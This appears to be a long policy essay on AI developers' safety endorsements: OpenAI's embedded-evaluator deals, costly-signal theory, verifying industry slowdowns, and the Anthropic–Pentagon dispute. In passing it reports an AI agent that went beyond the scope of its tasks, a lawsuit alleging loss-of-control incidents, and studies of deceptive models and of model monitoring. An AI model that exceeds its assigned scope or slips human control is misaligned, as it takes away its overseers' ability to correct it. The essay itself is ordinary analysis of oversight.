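The restrictions are hard to reconcile with "employee-like" access. If an engineer whom OpenAI has not approved tells an Apollo researcher over lunch that a safety test was rushed, the researcher must involve OpenAI before discussing it in substance. Apollo can publish what the engineer said only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. Employees don't need permission to speak to colleagues, and they can read the company's internal Slack messages. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale told Boise State Public Radio that none of the assessors can read those messages.

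The assessors' tasks differ from Amodei's proposal even more than their access does. He wanted embedded evaluators first to check whether a company keeps its own safety commitments, and Mowshowitz observed that none of the four assessors will do this at OpenAI. Amodei also proposed ongoing access, but the assessors' engagements have fixed ends or cover a single piece of work. Mowshowitz still welcomed the agreements as valuable work by credible organisations.

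### The dismissed researchers and OpenAI's reply

The sharpest criticism came from three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed in October. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face incident. He wrote that Altman's promise had been "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to abandon quietly. He thought embedded auditing would work only if auditors had an employee's access, rather than being hired for a specific job.

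Another, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in the week he left, outside auditors were negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements to their access. He said none of his colleagues had a good answer when he asked why they were negotiating at all, given that Altman had already promised employee-like access.

All three have a dispute with OpenAI, which accused them of mishandling sensitive information, so their account of the company's motives should be treated with caution. But their main point can be checked against the published terms, which are narrower than the promise. The dismissals may also affect the evaluations, since employees who have seen colleagues lose their jobs over dealings with outsiders may say less to an assessor, even when they have approval to talk.

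OpenAI replied that nobody had yet set standards for embedded evaluation and that it expected to deepen these relationships. It said assessors could ask to speak to staff not on the approved list and request statements about things they had learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

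Part of this defence is reasonable. CNA reported that developers worry evaluators could carry their secrets to a rival. An assessor such as METR may well end up working inside several competitors, so a company might sensibly start with a limited trial. But Altman did not promise a limited trial, and the lack of a standard doesn't explain why OpenAI chose not to let evaluators check whether it kept its own commitments.

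OpenAI has adopted a weaker practice than the one it endorsed, and has started to carry it out. No assessor has yet found a problem that would require OpenAI to delay an important model, so nobody knows whether it would keep up the practice if doing so seriously hurt its business.

### Which cause explains what

At least four events could have pushed OpenAI towards these agreements, and each explains a different part of what it did.

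The summer's incidents best explain why OpenAI wanted outside researchers at all. METR and Redwood arrived in July, and others investigated the Hugging Face incident weeks before Amodei's essay. Apollo had worked with OpenAI on earlier studies of deceptive behaviour in models. OpenAI would probably have kept working with these groups if Amodei had written nothing.

Amodei's promise best explains the wording of Altman's. But the November agreements didn't include ongoing access or checks on OpenAI's commitments, so they add no evidence that Anthropic's example changed what OpenAI does.

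The White House accord of 29 September fits the agreements better than Altman's promise does. Infosecurity Magazine described its four layers of control as systems for monitoring a model, an internal team to check those systems, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The accord did not include employee-like access. OpenAI's four assessors could satisfy it much more easily than Altman's promise, so OpenAI has a reason to cite the accord whether or not it caused the agreements.

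ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* treated OpenAI's reference to the accord as an admission that political pressure had forced the company to act. OpenAI said only that the assessments "support" its commitments under the accord. It did face political pressure, as California sued it in the week of the announcement, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The lawsuit might explain the timing of the announcement, but not OpenAI's decision to negotiate, because Balesni had seen the negotiations in October.

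The government added deadlines only in December. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the accord's six signatories had agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January they were to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they would aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. The dates are voluntary, and the companies did not agree on a deadline for the auditors to finish.

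These deadlines came too late to have caused Anthropic's choice of Accenture or OpenAI's agreements, but they could explain what Google, Meta and xAI do next. If those companies hire auditors in the last days of December, the government's deadline will be a better explanation than an essay they read in September. If one of them gives its auditor employee-like access, which the deadlines don't require, Anthropic's example will be a larger part of the explanation.

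The incidents and the government would probably have produced some kind of outside assessment of OpenAI even without Amodei's essay. The essay led Altman to promise more than that, and his promise gave critics a standard to use against the company in November. Without it, they might have welcomed the same agreements as a step forward.

### The evaluators' own conditions

On the day Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published five conditions that credible embedded evaluation would need to meet. The conditions, in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), are a more exact test than the phrase "employee-like access".

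| Condition | Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture | OpenAI's four agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators are independent and have no other significant business with the developer | Not met: Accenture is a major customer | Mixed: METR takes no money from AI companies, but OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire |
| Several evaluators bring different kinds of expertise | One named in September, with more promised | Largely met, though all four work on alignment and safeguards |
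| Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms | Rules on reporting still unsettled in September | Partly met: Apollo can disclose its limits, but Transluce can't publish on internal models |
| Evaluators are safe from retaliation and sure of their funding | Anthropic pays Accenture directly | OpenAI must agree to any further work |
| Access matches that of the developer's own senior staff doing similar work | Promised, with details unsettled | Not met |

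The independence condition allows a developer to pay its evaluator, provided the payment does not depend on the findings, and Anthropic has not announced any payment that depends on them. The objection to Accenture is that it does other business with Anthropic, which the condition explicitly forbids.

The condition about retaliation is the hardest to judge from outside, because OpenAI could punish an assessor that embarrassed it by declining to agree on the next project, without suing or dismissing it. METR's second assessment, on OpenAI's monitoring, already depends on the two sides agreeing what it should cover. An evaluator that expects to ask for more access later has a reason to soften its criticism.

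Several signatories later had to decide how firmly to insist on the conditions. Jacob Steinhardt, who runs Transluce, signed in a personal capacity, as did its chief scientist and its head of governance. Two months later, Transluce accepted six weeks of work with staff whom OpenAI had approved in advance. They may have decided that some access was better than none, and they may be right. But OpenAI also learned that it could recruit respected evaluators without meeting the minimum conditions they had published.

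Evaluators also have an interest in these conditions, since they would get a lot of work from a rule requiring every developer to host several well-funded teams. That is a reason for someone other than the evaluators and the developers to write the final version, though not to dismiss the list, which many academics also signed.

Even evaluators who had everything on the list might miss a danger. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it was very difficult to ensure that test results meant much outside the test's particular settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that there are more sources of variation when a test covers many agents working together instead of one model. The Hugging Face incident involved many agents working together.

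### Whether development slowed down

Amodei's essay also urged companies to improve their models' abilities more slowly, and it is harder to tell whether any have done so than whether they have used outside evaluators. He thought that "an extra year or two" before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time well. But he also wrote that pacing did not mean halting training, and that progress would still seem fast. Anthropic's immediate, unilateral commitment covered only the evaluators. Limits on the rate of progress were left to a later step that needed other companies and, for legal reasons, probably the government.

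A company that keeps releasing models therefore hasn't necessarily broken a promise. When Anthropic announced the Accenture partnership, it said it would continue to train and release frontier models, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*. Readers who saw only the headlines about a slowdown might have expected otherwise.

OpenAI's clearest interruption was its August slowdown, which followed the Hugging Face incident and the early warnings about Astra. The slowdown came before the essay, so the essay can't have caused it. ITPro also reported that OpenAI decided not to release its next Astra model because the new agent went beyond the scope of its tasks. In both cases OpenAI was responding to its own models' behavior.

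Anthropic's six-week training delay is a better candidate for a voluntary slowdown, because the company did not attribute it to an incident. But Anthropic was the endorser, so the delay is evidence that Amodei meant what he wrote, not that he influenced a rival. The delay is also short compared with his goal. To gain one extra year, Anthropic would need between eight and nine such delays, without speeding up between them.

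A slower pace keeps adding to a developer's delay, but a pause adds nothing more once work resumes at the old speed. If Birch stops for two weeks after an accident and then resumes at its old speed, it will be two weeks behind its original schedule a year later. If it works at four-fifths of its old speed for the whole year, it will be more than ten weeks behind. The incidents of 2026 led to pauses, whereas Amodei had called for something closer to a sustained slowdown.

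Release dates alone can't show whether the second kind has begun. Amodei thinks AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer because it increasingly helps to build its successors. If he is right, a developer could hold back a good deal and still release models more often than it did in 2025. To detect restraint, an outsider would need to know what the developer could have done but chose not to, such as start a training run it postponed or release a finished model it kept for further tests.

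Embedded evaluators were supposed to supply that information. Amodei called embedding them the key step in verifying any commitment to a slower pace, because they could watch training as it happened. OpenAI's four assessors will examine its models, one of its training runs and its alignment tests, but not whether it keeps its commitments. If OpenAI promised in January to slow down, Anthropic would still be unable to verify that it had.

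## What makes an endorsement credible

Until a developer can see what its rivals do internally, it has to judge their promises partly by what those rivals give up or risk by making them. An insincere developer can repeat anything a sincere one writes, but it is less likely to copy an action that would ruin a company that was bluffing.

### A price that only honest companies will pay

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence worked out when an act of this kind conveys information, using education as his example. Employers can't observe ability directly, but able students may find a degree easier to earn than other students do. A degree could then identify the able students, even if it taught them nothing the employer needs. It couldn't do so if it were equally hard for everyone to earn.

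Suppose customers, officials and rivals would treat Alder better if they believed it followed its own safety policies, and that being believed is worth 10 to Alder. Alder can open itself to outside inspection. The downside of inspection is 4 if Alder follows its policies, mostly from staff time and lost secrecy, and 15 if it doesn't, because the inspectors may expose it.

| What the developer does | Gain if it follows its policies | Gain if it does not |
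|---|---|---|
| Opens to inspection when being believed is worth 10 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 10 − 15 = −5 |
| Issues a press statement that people believe | 10 − 0 = 10 | 10 − 0 = 10 |
| Opens to inspection when being believed is worth 20 | 20 − 4 = 16 | 20 − 15 = 5 |

A developer that does nothing gets a payoff of 0. When being believed is worth 10, only a developer that follows its policies opens up, so Birch can believe any developer that opens up. Issuing a press statement doesn't lower a developer's payoff, so developers issue one whether or not they follow their policies. As in Aumann's objection, Birch therefore learns nothing from the statement.

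Alder's decision to let inspectors in works as a signal only while being believed is worth between 4 and 15. Below 4, even an honest developer keeps inspectors out. At 20, both kinds of developer let them in, so Birch can't learn anything from the decision itself, though the inspectors may still find something.

A company that is about to sell shares has more to gain from being believed, so its promises deserve more suspicion than they did a year earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI are both in this position in 2026. But investors can sue a listed company that misleads them, so lying also becomes more expensive.

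Stricter inspection can make an endorsement credible again. Suppose inspection costs every developer 4, and inspectors have a 55% chance of catching a developer that breaks its policies, which then loses another 20. That developer's expected cost is 4 + 0.55 × 20 = 15, as before. If being believed is worth 20, inspectors would need to catch it more than 80% of the time to deter it from endorsing.

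Patell and Guest (2026) describe a similar difficulty between governments in *Demonstrating Restraint*, which examines how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. In what they call the power shift problem, a sacrifice that looks large today may be trivial beside what a country could gain from such AI. In the type shift problem, a government means what it says, but its personnel or aims later change. Alder could likewise pass an honest inspection in January and have a new chief executive by June, so Birch should give more weight to ongoing inspections.

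### Four kinds of costly signal

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Imbrie, Daniels and Toner for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sorts costly signals into four kinds. They differ in when the sender incurs the cost and whether its later conduct changes that cost.

| Signal | When the developer pays | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | Altman publicly promised evaluators employee-like access |
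| Sunk costs | At once, whatever it does afterwards | Anthropic kept a powerful model off general release |
| Instalment costs | Over time, whatever it does afterwards | Anthropic waited to release the first Claude |
| Reducible costs | At once, but its later conduct can earn some of the money back | Anthropic paid for interpretability research years before it had a commercial use |

Patell and Guest argue that a tying-hands signal, such as a public promise, is credible only if even an aggressive sender would lose more than it gained by breaking the promise. Altman's promise commits OpenAI only weakly. If criticism in November would hurt OpenAI less than granting full access, OpenAI is better off not granting it.

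In April 2026, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model it had built, off general release. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, the company published a 244-page description of it but offered the model only to selected technology partners, so that they could strengthen their defences against its hacking abilities. Anthropic cannot recover any revenue it gave up by limiting access.

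The danger seems to have been real, even if calling a model too dangerous to sell is also good advertising. By Anthropic's account, the model found more than 10,000 serious software vulnerabilities in its first weeks with the partners. A harder problem is that a careless company can also give up revenue. Patell and Guest point out that sunk costs distinguish an honest sender from a dishonest one only if the honest sender wants to be believed more than the dishonest one does. A company that planned to win trust and then exploit it might want to be believed even more.

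*Decoding Intentions* classed the delay of the first Claude as an instalment cost. Anthropic held the model back until another company had released a similar one, and lost possible revenue while it waited. Although the definition of instalment costs doesn't mention it, each month that Alder keeps paying gives Birch fresh evidence of what Alder wants now, which partly answers the worry that Alder's intentions might change. Alder can stop paying, but Birch may notice.

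CSET gives investment in more interpretable models as an example of a reducible cost. A developer that uses interpretability research to find and fix faults recovers some of its money through better models. Anthropic also recovered some through recruitment, as Amodei has said, and a company with no interest in safety might have paid for the research just to attract recruits.

A developer could make its endorsement more credible by putting down a deposit that it would lose if it broke its commitment. Patell and Guest suggest that a government could do this by placing assets in escrow. In the prisoner's dilemma between Alder and Birch, a company received 5 rather than 4 if it skipped outside testing while its rival adopted it. If inspectors had a 50% chance of catching it, a deposit of more than 2 would make the expected loss from cheating larger than the gain of 1. No leading developer has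 announced such a deposit, although it would probably convince rivals more than another essay would.

### The quarrel over *Decoding Intentions*

Helen Toner, one of the report's three authors, was also on the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI. The report praised Anthropic for avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting" that the release of ChatGPT appeared to cause, as quoted in The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*.

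Altman complained to Toner that the paper put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company over a data breach, according to an email that The New York Times saw and Futurism described. Toner later alleged that Altman then started "lying to other board members" to get her removed (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). Altman reportedly called his approach "ham-fisted" but denied manipulating anyone.

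The board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he returned within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. The paper did not cause his dismissal. Toner told The Wall Street Journal that the decision was about trust, not AI safety, Robison (2023) reported in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*. She also said that the directors were already seriously discussing his removal when the quarrel over the paper began. In 2026, she testified that a starting point was the concerns OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever had brought to her, Fortune (2026) reported.

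The quarrel shows that a costly act by one developer can embarrass another, since outsiders used Anthropic's delay as a standard for judging OpenAI. Altman complained about how the comparison would look during a federal investigation, which fits the view that endorsements affect rivals by influencing enforcers. These accounts give no sign that OpenAI began releasing models more slowly as a result.

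### Advocates with panels on their own roofs

A campaign to spread solar panels in Connecticut provides field evidence that actions persuade better than words. Kraft-Todd, Bollinger and colleagues (2018), in *Credibility-enhancing displays promote the provision of non-normative public goods*, studied 58 towns with a total of 1.4 million residents. Each town had a volunteer ambassador who urged neighbours to buy panels through a group scheme. The organisers mostly chose officials and other well-connected people, and about two-thirds of the ambassadors did not buy panels through the scheme themselves.

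Ambassadors who had panels from the scheme recruited 62.8% more residents than those who did not, or about 49 households instead of 30.

Enthusiastic ambassadors might be more likely both to buy panels and to recruit well, so the researchers also used the suitability of ambassadors' roofs as an instrumental variable. A shaded roof can stop an ambassador from installing panels but shouldn't make the ambassador any less enthusiastic. The effect remained in this analysis. Kraft-Todd and colleagues had estimated the effect at 38% in a near-final draft covering 56 towns, so its direction is more certain than its size.

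They then ran three online experiments, randomly assigning 1,805 people to read about different ambassadors. In one, participants rated their willingness to install panels at 5.06 out of 7 if the ambassador had installed them and 3.97 if not.

Another experiment also told participants about a private remark that someone had overheard the ambassador make. Willingness averaged 4.89 when the ambassador had no panels from the scheme but privately believed in them, and 2.46 when the ambassador had installed them but privately didn't believe in them. Participants cared mainly about what the ambassador thought, and the panels mattered mostly as evidence of that. If Alder let inspectors in but its executives called them a publicity exercise in a leaked message, Birch would probably believe the message.

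The theory behind the study, which resembles Spence's, concerns acts that should benefit a person who holds a belief and hurt a person who doesn't. For example, someone who claims a wild mushroom is safe becomes much more convincing by eating it.

A neighbour who buys solar panels loses nothing if the rest of the street doesn't, but Birch may lose customers if it is the only company to adopt outside testing. The study therefore supports the idea that Alder's own testing could persuade Birch that testing is worthwhile. It offers less support for the idea that Birch could then count on Alder to keep testing, because a company can end outside testing more easily than a household can remove solar panels.

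### Checking claims and watching conduct

Alder can also make its endorsement more credible by wording it so that other people can check it. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) defines a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement that people can use evidence and arguments to judge how likely it is to be true. "An outside laboratory had each of our models for ten days before release" meets that definition if the laboratory will confirm the dates, while "We take testing seriously" does not.

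"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" compares AI with air travel. Passengers trust an aircraft maker because of the rules, technologies and institutions around it, not because of its safety publicity. For AI, the paper proposes tools such as outside audits, rewards for people who report flaws, records of how a developer built and used a system, and precise measurement of the computing power used in a project. Measuring computing power could make promises to slow down easier to check, because a developer that said it had not started a large training run could account for how it had used its chips.

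They asked whether a developer could verify that its competitors were following best practice. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic did a little of this by running their own safety tests on each other's models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic tested four of OpenAI's models, and each company relaxed some external safeguards for these tests. Such tests can show how a rival's model behaves, but not whether the rival rushed its own testing or has a more dangerous model that nobody outside the company has seen.

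Brundage and colleagues accept that some important claims can't be verified, and that society would need institutions that give developers reasons to behave well as well. Developers also choose which claims to make. Alder could offer excellent evidence of how long its tests ran and say nothing about what it did with the results.

Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, puts more weight on conduct. Rosenstock argues that a statement of ethical commitment can't signal ethical intent by itself, because such statements would first have to correlate reliably with ethical behaviour. Anything a company visibly does may be informative, even if the company didn't mean it as a message. For example, OpenAI presumably didn't write its list of staff whom evaluators may interview for Anthropic's benefit, but Anthropic can learn from the list what OpenAI means by "employee-like".

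Conduct can mislead too. Suppose a careful Alder would delay three models in ten for safety reasons, and a careless Alder would delay one in ten because of technical trouble that looks the same from outside. If Birch starts out thinking the two equally likely, one delay should raise its estimate that Alder is careful to:

0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 75%

That is above the two-thirds Birch needed in the assurance game, assuming that a careful Alder will adopt. If investors began to admire delays and a careless Alder started delaying one model in four, the same delay would raise Birch's estimate only to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.25), or about 55%, and Birch would skip. Rosenstock warns of this kind of gaming, in which people learn that a signal brings rewards and the signal becomes a weaker sign of the behaviour behind it.

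Promises are still useful because they help rivals interpret conduct. If Alder has said it will wait whenever the laboratory asks for more time, and then does so, Birch is unlikely to attribute the delay to technical trouble. Without the promise, Birch might not know that the request mattered.

### "We will if you will"

In June 2026 the Anthropic Institute, an arm of Anthropic, published *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. The paper proposed building systems that would let developers verify that others around the world had slowed or stopped. If such systems existed, Anthropic expected to slow down or temporarily pause, provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

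Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was urging an industrywide pause, and noted that the company was preparing to go public at a value of almost $1 trillion. Anthropic's statement was more guarded. The company said the world should have the option of a slowdown, and its phrase "we expect that we would" is closer to a forecast than a promise.

A condition can still make a promise easier to believe. Suppose Alder and Birch are deciding whether to slow down in the original assurance game. If Alder promises to slow down whatever happens, Birch has reason to doubt it, because if Birch raced, Alder would get 0 by slowing down and 2 by racing. Alder avoids the risk of getting 0 if it promises to slow down only when Birch does. Once Birch has slowed down, Alder gets 4 by keeping its word and 3 by breaking it, so Birch can believe the promise without assuming that Alder is generous.

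In the prisoner's dilemma, Alder would get 5 by racing while Birch slowed down, so the condition isn't enough. Birch also has to find out in time to respond. Suppose the two companies agree to slow down for 12 months and the payoffs are monthly. If both keep to the agreement, each gets 12 × 4 = 48. If Alder cheats for *k* months before Birch notices, and both race after that, Alder gets:

5*k* + 2(12 − *k*) = 24 + 3*k*

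Alder gains from cheating only if it goes unnoticed for more than eight months. But *When AI builds itself* warns that a company that continues while others pause could take the lead. If that possibility raised the value of secret progress from 5 to 16 a month, Alder's net gain from cheating unnoticed for *k* months would be 14*k* − 24, which is positive after less than two months. Inspectors therefore need to detect cheating sooner when developers think they are closer to a decisive advance.

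Alder and Birch each promise to slow down if the other verifiably does. If neither can verify a slowdown, the promises are empty, because both developers can continue at full speed for years without breaking their word. A developer that never intended to slow down could make this promise as easily as a sincere one, so in Spence's terms it is no more credible than a press statement.

Verifying a pause would be hard. Favaro and Clark write that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. Earlier systems for verifying arms agreements took decades to build. Scientific American noted that the massive computing infrastructure behind frontier AI makes any slowdown harder to monitor or enforce. Favaro and Clark also write that a credible pause would need several well-resourced developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions. Someone would have to decide what starts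 the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. The Council on Foreign Relations called the proposal "an extremely complex process of AI arms control".

Inspectors would have to rule out secret projects as well as examine known ones. Patell and Guest think that proving a country has no undisclosed system might require tracking large amounts of its computing power. A single false accusation might also end the slowdown. If inspectors wrongly accused each of five honest rivals in 5% of inspection rounds, about 23% of rounds would produce at least one false accusation.

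The clauses that let developers lower their safeguards when rivals do are also conditional promises. A developer with poor information about its rivals can invoke such a clause by mistake and lower its safeguards, whereas a company that will slow down only with proof that its rivals are slowing down too would continue at the same pace.

Anthropic could make its statement more informative by funding ways to check it. The institute said it would conduct research and help build the necessary systems. A company that plans to cheat should have less reason to do such work, because its rivals could use the same systems to catch it. Anthropic moved in this direction in September, when it promised unconditionally to admit embedded evaluators, who could eventually tell OpenAI whether Anthropic had slowed down. But rivals can't meet Anthropic's own condition until they admit evaluators with permission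 to check.

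## Whether reputation rewards endorsers and costs holdouts

Rivals that can't verify a promise can still see how customers and governments react to it. If one developer promises outside testing and wins customers from a rival, the rival has a commercial reason to make the same promise. If customers don't care, or a government retaliates against the developer that made the promise, the rival has a reason to keep quiet.

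Executives and analysts often claim, mostly by guesswork, that safety attracts customers. Some of the few measurements come from a dispute in early 2026 between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

The Pentagon had contracts worth $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Hunterbrook's *Did The Pentagon-OpenAI Deal Kill BigBear?* The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to let it use Claude for any lawful purpose, a demand Mowshowitz called highly unusual in *A Tale of Three Contracts*. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, published on 26 February, Amodei (2026) refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement.

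He thought the law on surveillance was too weak to rely on. The government can lawfully buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life. He objected more narrowly to autonomous weapons, because he thought current models were too unreliable to control them, but he accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence.

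According to Amodei, the Department threatened to remove Claude from its systems, to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to comply, and to label the company a "supply chain risk", a label the government had never given an American company. The Department confirmed the label in a letter on 4 March. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei wrote that the label applied only to customers' use of Claude in direct work on the Department's contracts.

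OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Department on 27 February, the day after Amodei's statement.

### What customers did

The next day, American uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% from the day before, according to estimates from the app-analytics firm Sensor Tower reported in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026). Claude's American downloads more than doubled in two days, rising 37% on 27 February and another 51% on 28 February. Its revenue from in-app subscriptions rose about 60% over the same two days. Claude reached the top of Apple's American app chart, and on 2 March its American downloads exceeded ChatGPT's for the first time.

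OpenAI lost far fewer users than the uninstall figure suggests. Lee put ChatGPT's daily American users 2% below the previous week's level. ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large as Claude's, so if Claude had doubled its audience by drawing users only from ChatGPT, ChatGPT would have lost less than 2% of its own.

Claude had also been climbing the app chart before Amodei's statement, from 124th on 28 January to within about 20 or 30 places of the top by 22 February. Reports of the dispute had begun in January and may have helped, but EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* also credited new products and viral marketing. It cited card transactions from about 28 million American consumers showing that Claude's paid subscriptions more than doubled in early 2026.

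Some of the new customers seem to have stayed. By late June, Claude had 75% more paying consumers than in January, according to The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026). This increase is smaller than the earlier figure, either because some subscribers left or because the two comparisons start from different dates.

ChatGPT was losing market share long before the boycott. Its share of the American mobile market fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* Fortune (2026) reported that over roughly the same period, Google's Gemini rose from 14.7% to 25.2% and xAI's Grok from 1.6% to 15.2%. Grok's rise suggests that customers were not choosing on safety, since xAI has one of the weakest safety records among the large American developers. Gemini's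 downloads also rose 9% during the dispute, although Google had a Pentagon contract of its own.

Organisers of the boycott claimed more than 2.5 million supporters, a figure that The Business Standard's *Over 2.5m users boycott ChatGPT after OpenAI-Pentagon deal* traced to website pledges, social media shares and app data. That is less than 0.3% of ChatGPT's 900 million users. If all 2.5 million left and one in twenty had been paying $20 a month, OpenAI would lose $30 million a year in revenue, well below the $200 million value of each Pentagon contract.

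The academic commentary *Pathways to AGI* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's mission and its market might be better aligned than critics had assumed. The download figures support this only in part, because Claude's gains depended on OpenAI accepting uses that Anthropic had refused. If OpenAI had refused them too, its customers would have had less reason to switch. A rival that copies a popular refusal can therefore expect to avoid losing customers, but not to gain as many as the company that refused first.

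Less is known about business customers, who matter more to Anthropic's revenue. Albergotti (2024) reported in *Inside Google DeepMind's effort to understand its own creations* that OpenAI's competitors believed safety could win them clients. But software developers seem to choose models for other reasons. In February 2026 the most-used model on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, came from the Chinese company MiniMax, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026).

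### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI announced three red lines of its own. Two matched Anthropic's, and the third ruled out high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. OpenAI said in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that several other developers generally shared these limits, so the list alone is weak evidence that OpenAI copied Anthropic.

The contract allowed "all lawful purposes", a term Anthropic had refused to accept. It barred OpenAI's system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Department policy required human control. Anthropic's limit would have applied regardless of what the law required.

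OpenAI argued that its technical controls made up for this. Its models would run only in the cloud, and it thought a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself. The models would also run with OpenAI's own safety filters, and cleared OpenAI staff would be involved. These controls might restrain the Department better than a written ban, but outsiders can't check whether they do.

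On 2 March, two days after the jump in uninstalls, OpenAI published an amendment barring the Department from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including by buying personal data. Amodei had named purchased data as a gap in the law in his statement four days earlier. Altman admitted that "we shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday", as quoted in eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*.

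The amendment is the best evidence from the dispute that reputation changed a rival's conduct. It came three days after the agreement, addressed a specific point Anthropic had raised, and became part of the contract. OpenAI said it was only making a shared understanding explicit, but it would probably not have reopened the agreement if nobody had complained. However, the word "intentionally" leaves the Department some room, and the "all lawful purposes" clause stayed.

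OpenAI adopted Anthropic's limits in principle and put some of their substance in writing. It also took on classified work while Anthropic was being pushed out. It asked the Department to offer every developer the same terms and opposed the supply chain label, but gave up none of its own business in doing so.

Google and xAI kept pursuing military work. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reported that Google DeepMind and other developers had dropped earlier bans on military uses and joined xAI in seeking defence partnerships. Neither company turned down the terms Anthropic had refused, which would have been the most important form of support.

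### How the government responded

American courts disagreed about whether the government could punish Anthropic. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, found that officials had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation of the company as a supply chain risk under a different law.

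The majority in a US federal court ruling had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But they held that the supply chain risk label depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", and that the Pentagon could reasonably fear restrictions built into Claude. The dissenting judge thought the law did not cover a contractor that enforced its restrictions honestly and openly.

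A lawyer at Birch would probably conclude from the ruling that a company can lose its military customers by limiting military use, however good its reasons. The dispute also cost Anthropic an investor, because 1789 Capital, a venture firm with ties to Donald Trump Jr., dropped its plan to put several hundred million dollars into the company.

But four days after the ruling, Anthropic signed the White House accord, which included outside evaluation. The administration had punished Anthropic for limiting what the government could do with AI, but it welcomed outside evaluation, which mostly affected developers. Rivals therefore have less reason to fear the government if they adopt outside evaluation than if they copy Anthropic's restrictions on military use.

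### Staff

The evidence on staff consists mostly of individual cases. In May 2024 a leading safety researcher left OpenAI for Anthropic, which fits Amodei's claim that good practices attract recruits. But a move like that also removes someone who could have argued for the same practices at the old company. If Alder's reputation attracts six of the ten Birch engineers who want outside testing, Birch can refuse it more easily.

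People who join a company for its safety record may also become its most damaging critics. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, and Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, responded by estimating a greater than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*.

A developer can protect its reputation by discouraging staff from speaking out. The Future of Life Institute found Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable, but said the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Recruits may hear less about problems at such a company than at one that lets its staff complain.

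### What investors were paying for

Amodei published his September essay while Anthropic was preparing to go public at a target value of $2 trillion. The analyst Carolina Milanesi told TheWrap that "safety credibility is the thing public investors are being asked to pay for" and that the essay reinforced that credibility. TheWrap also suggested that a call for a slowdown could lower Wall Street's expectations of how fast Anthropic should move. If this reading is right, the essay would have benefited Anthropic even if every rival had ignored it.

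It is harder to show that investors pay for safety. Anthropic's target valuation was about twice that of its previous funding round, but its revenue had also grown twelvefold in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Investors also bought into SpaceX, which owns xAI, at $1.7 trillion. This suggests that a poor safety record need not prevent a successful share sale, but it doesn't show that investors were indifferent to xAI's record, because SpaceX also has large businesses outside AI.

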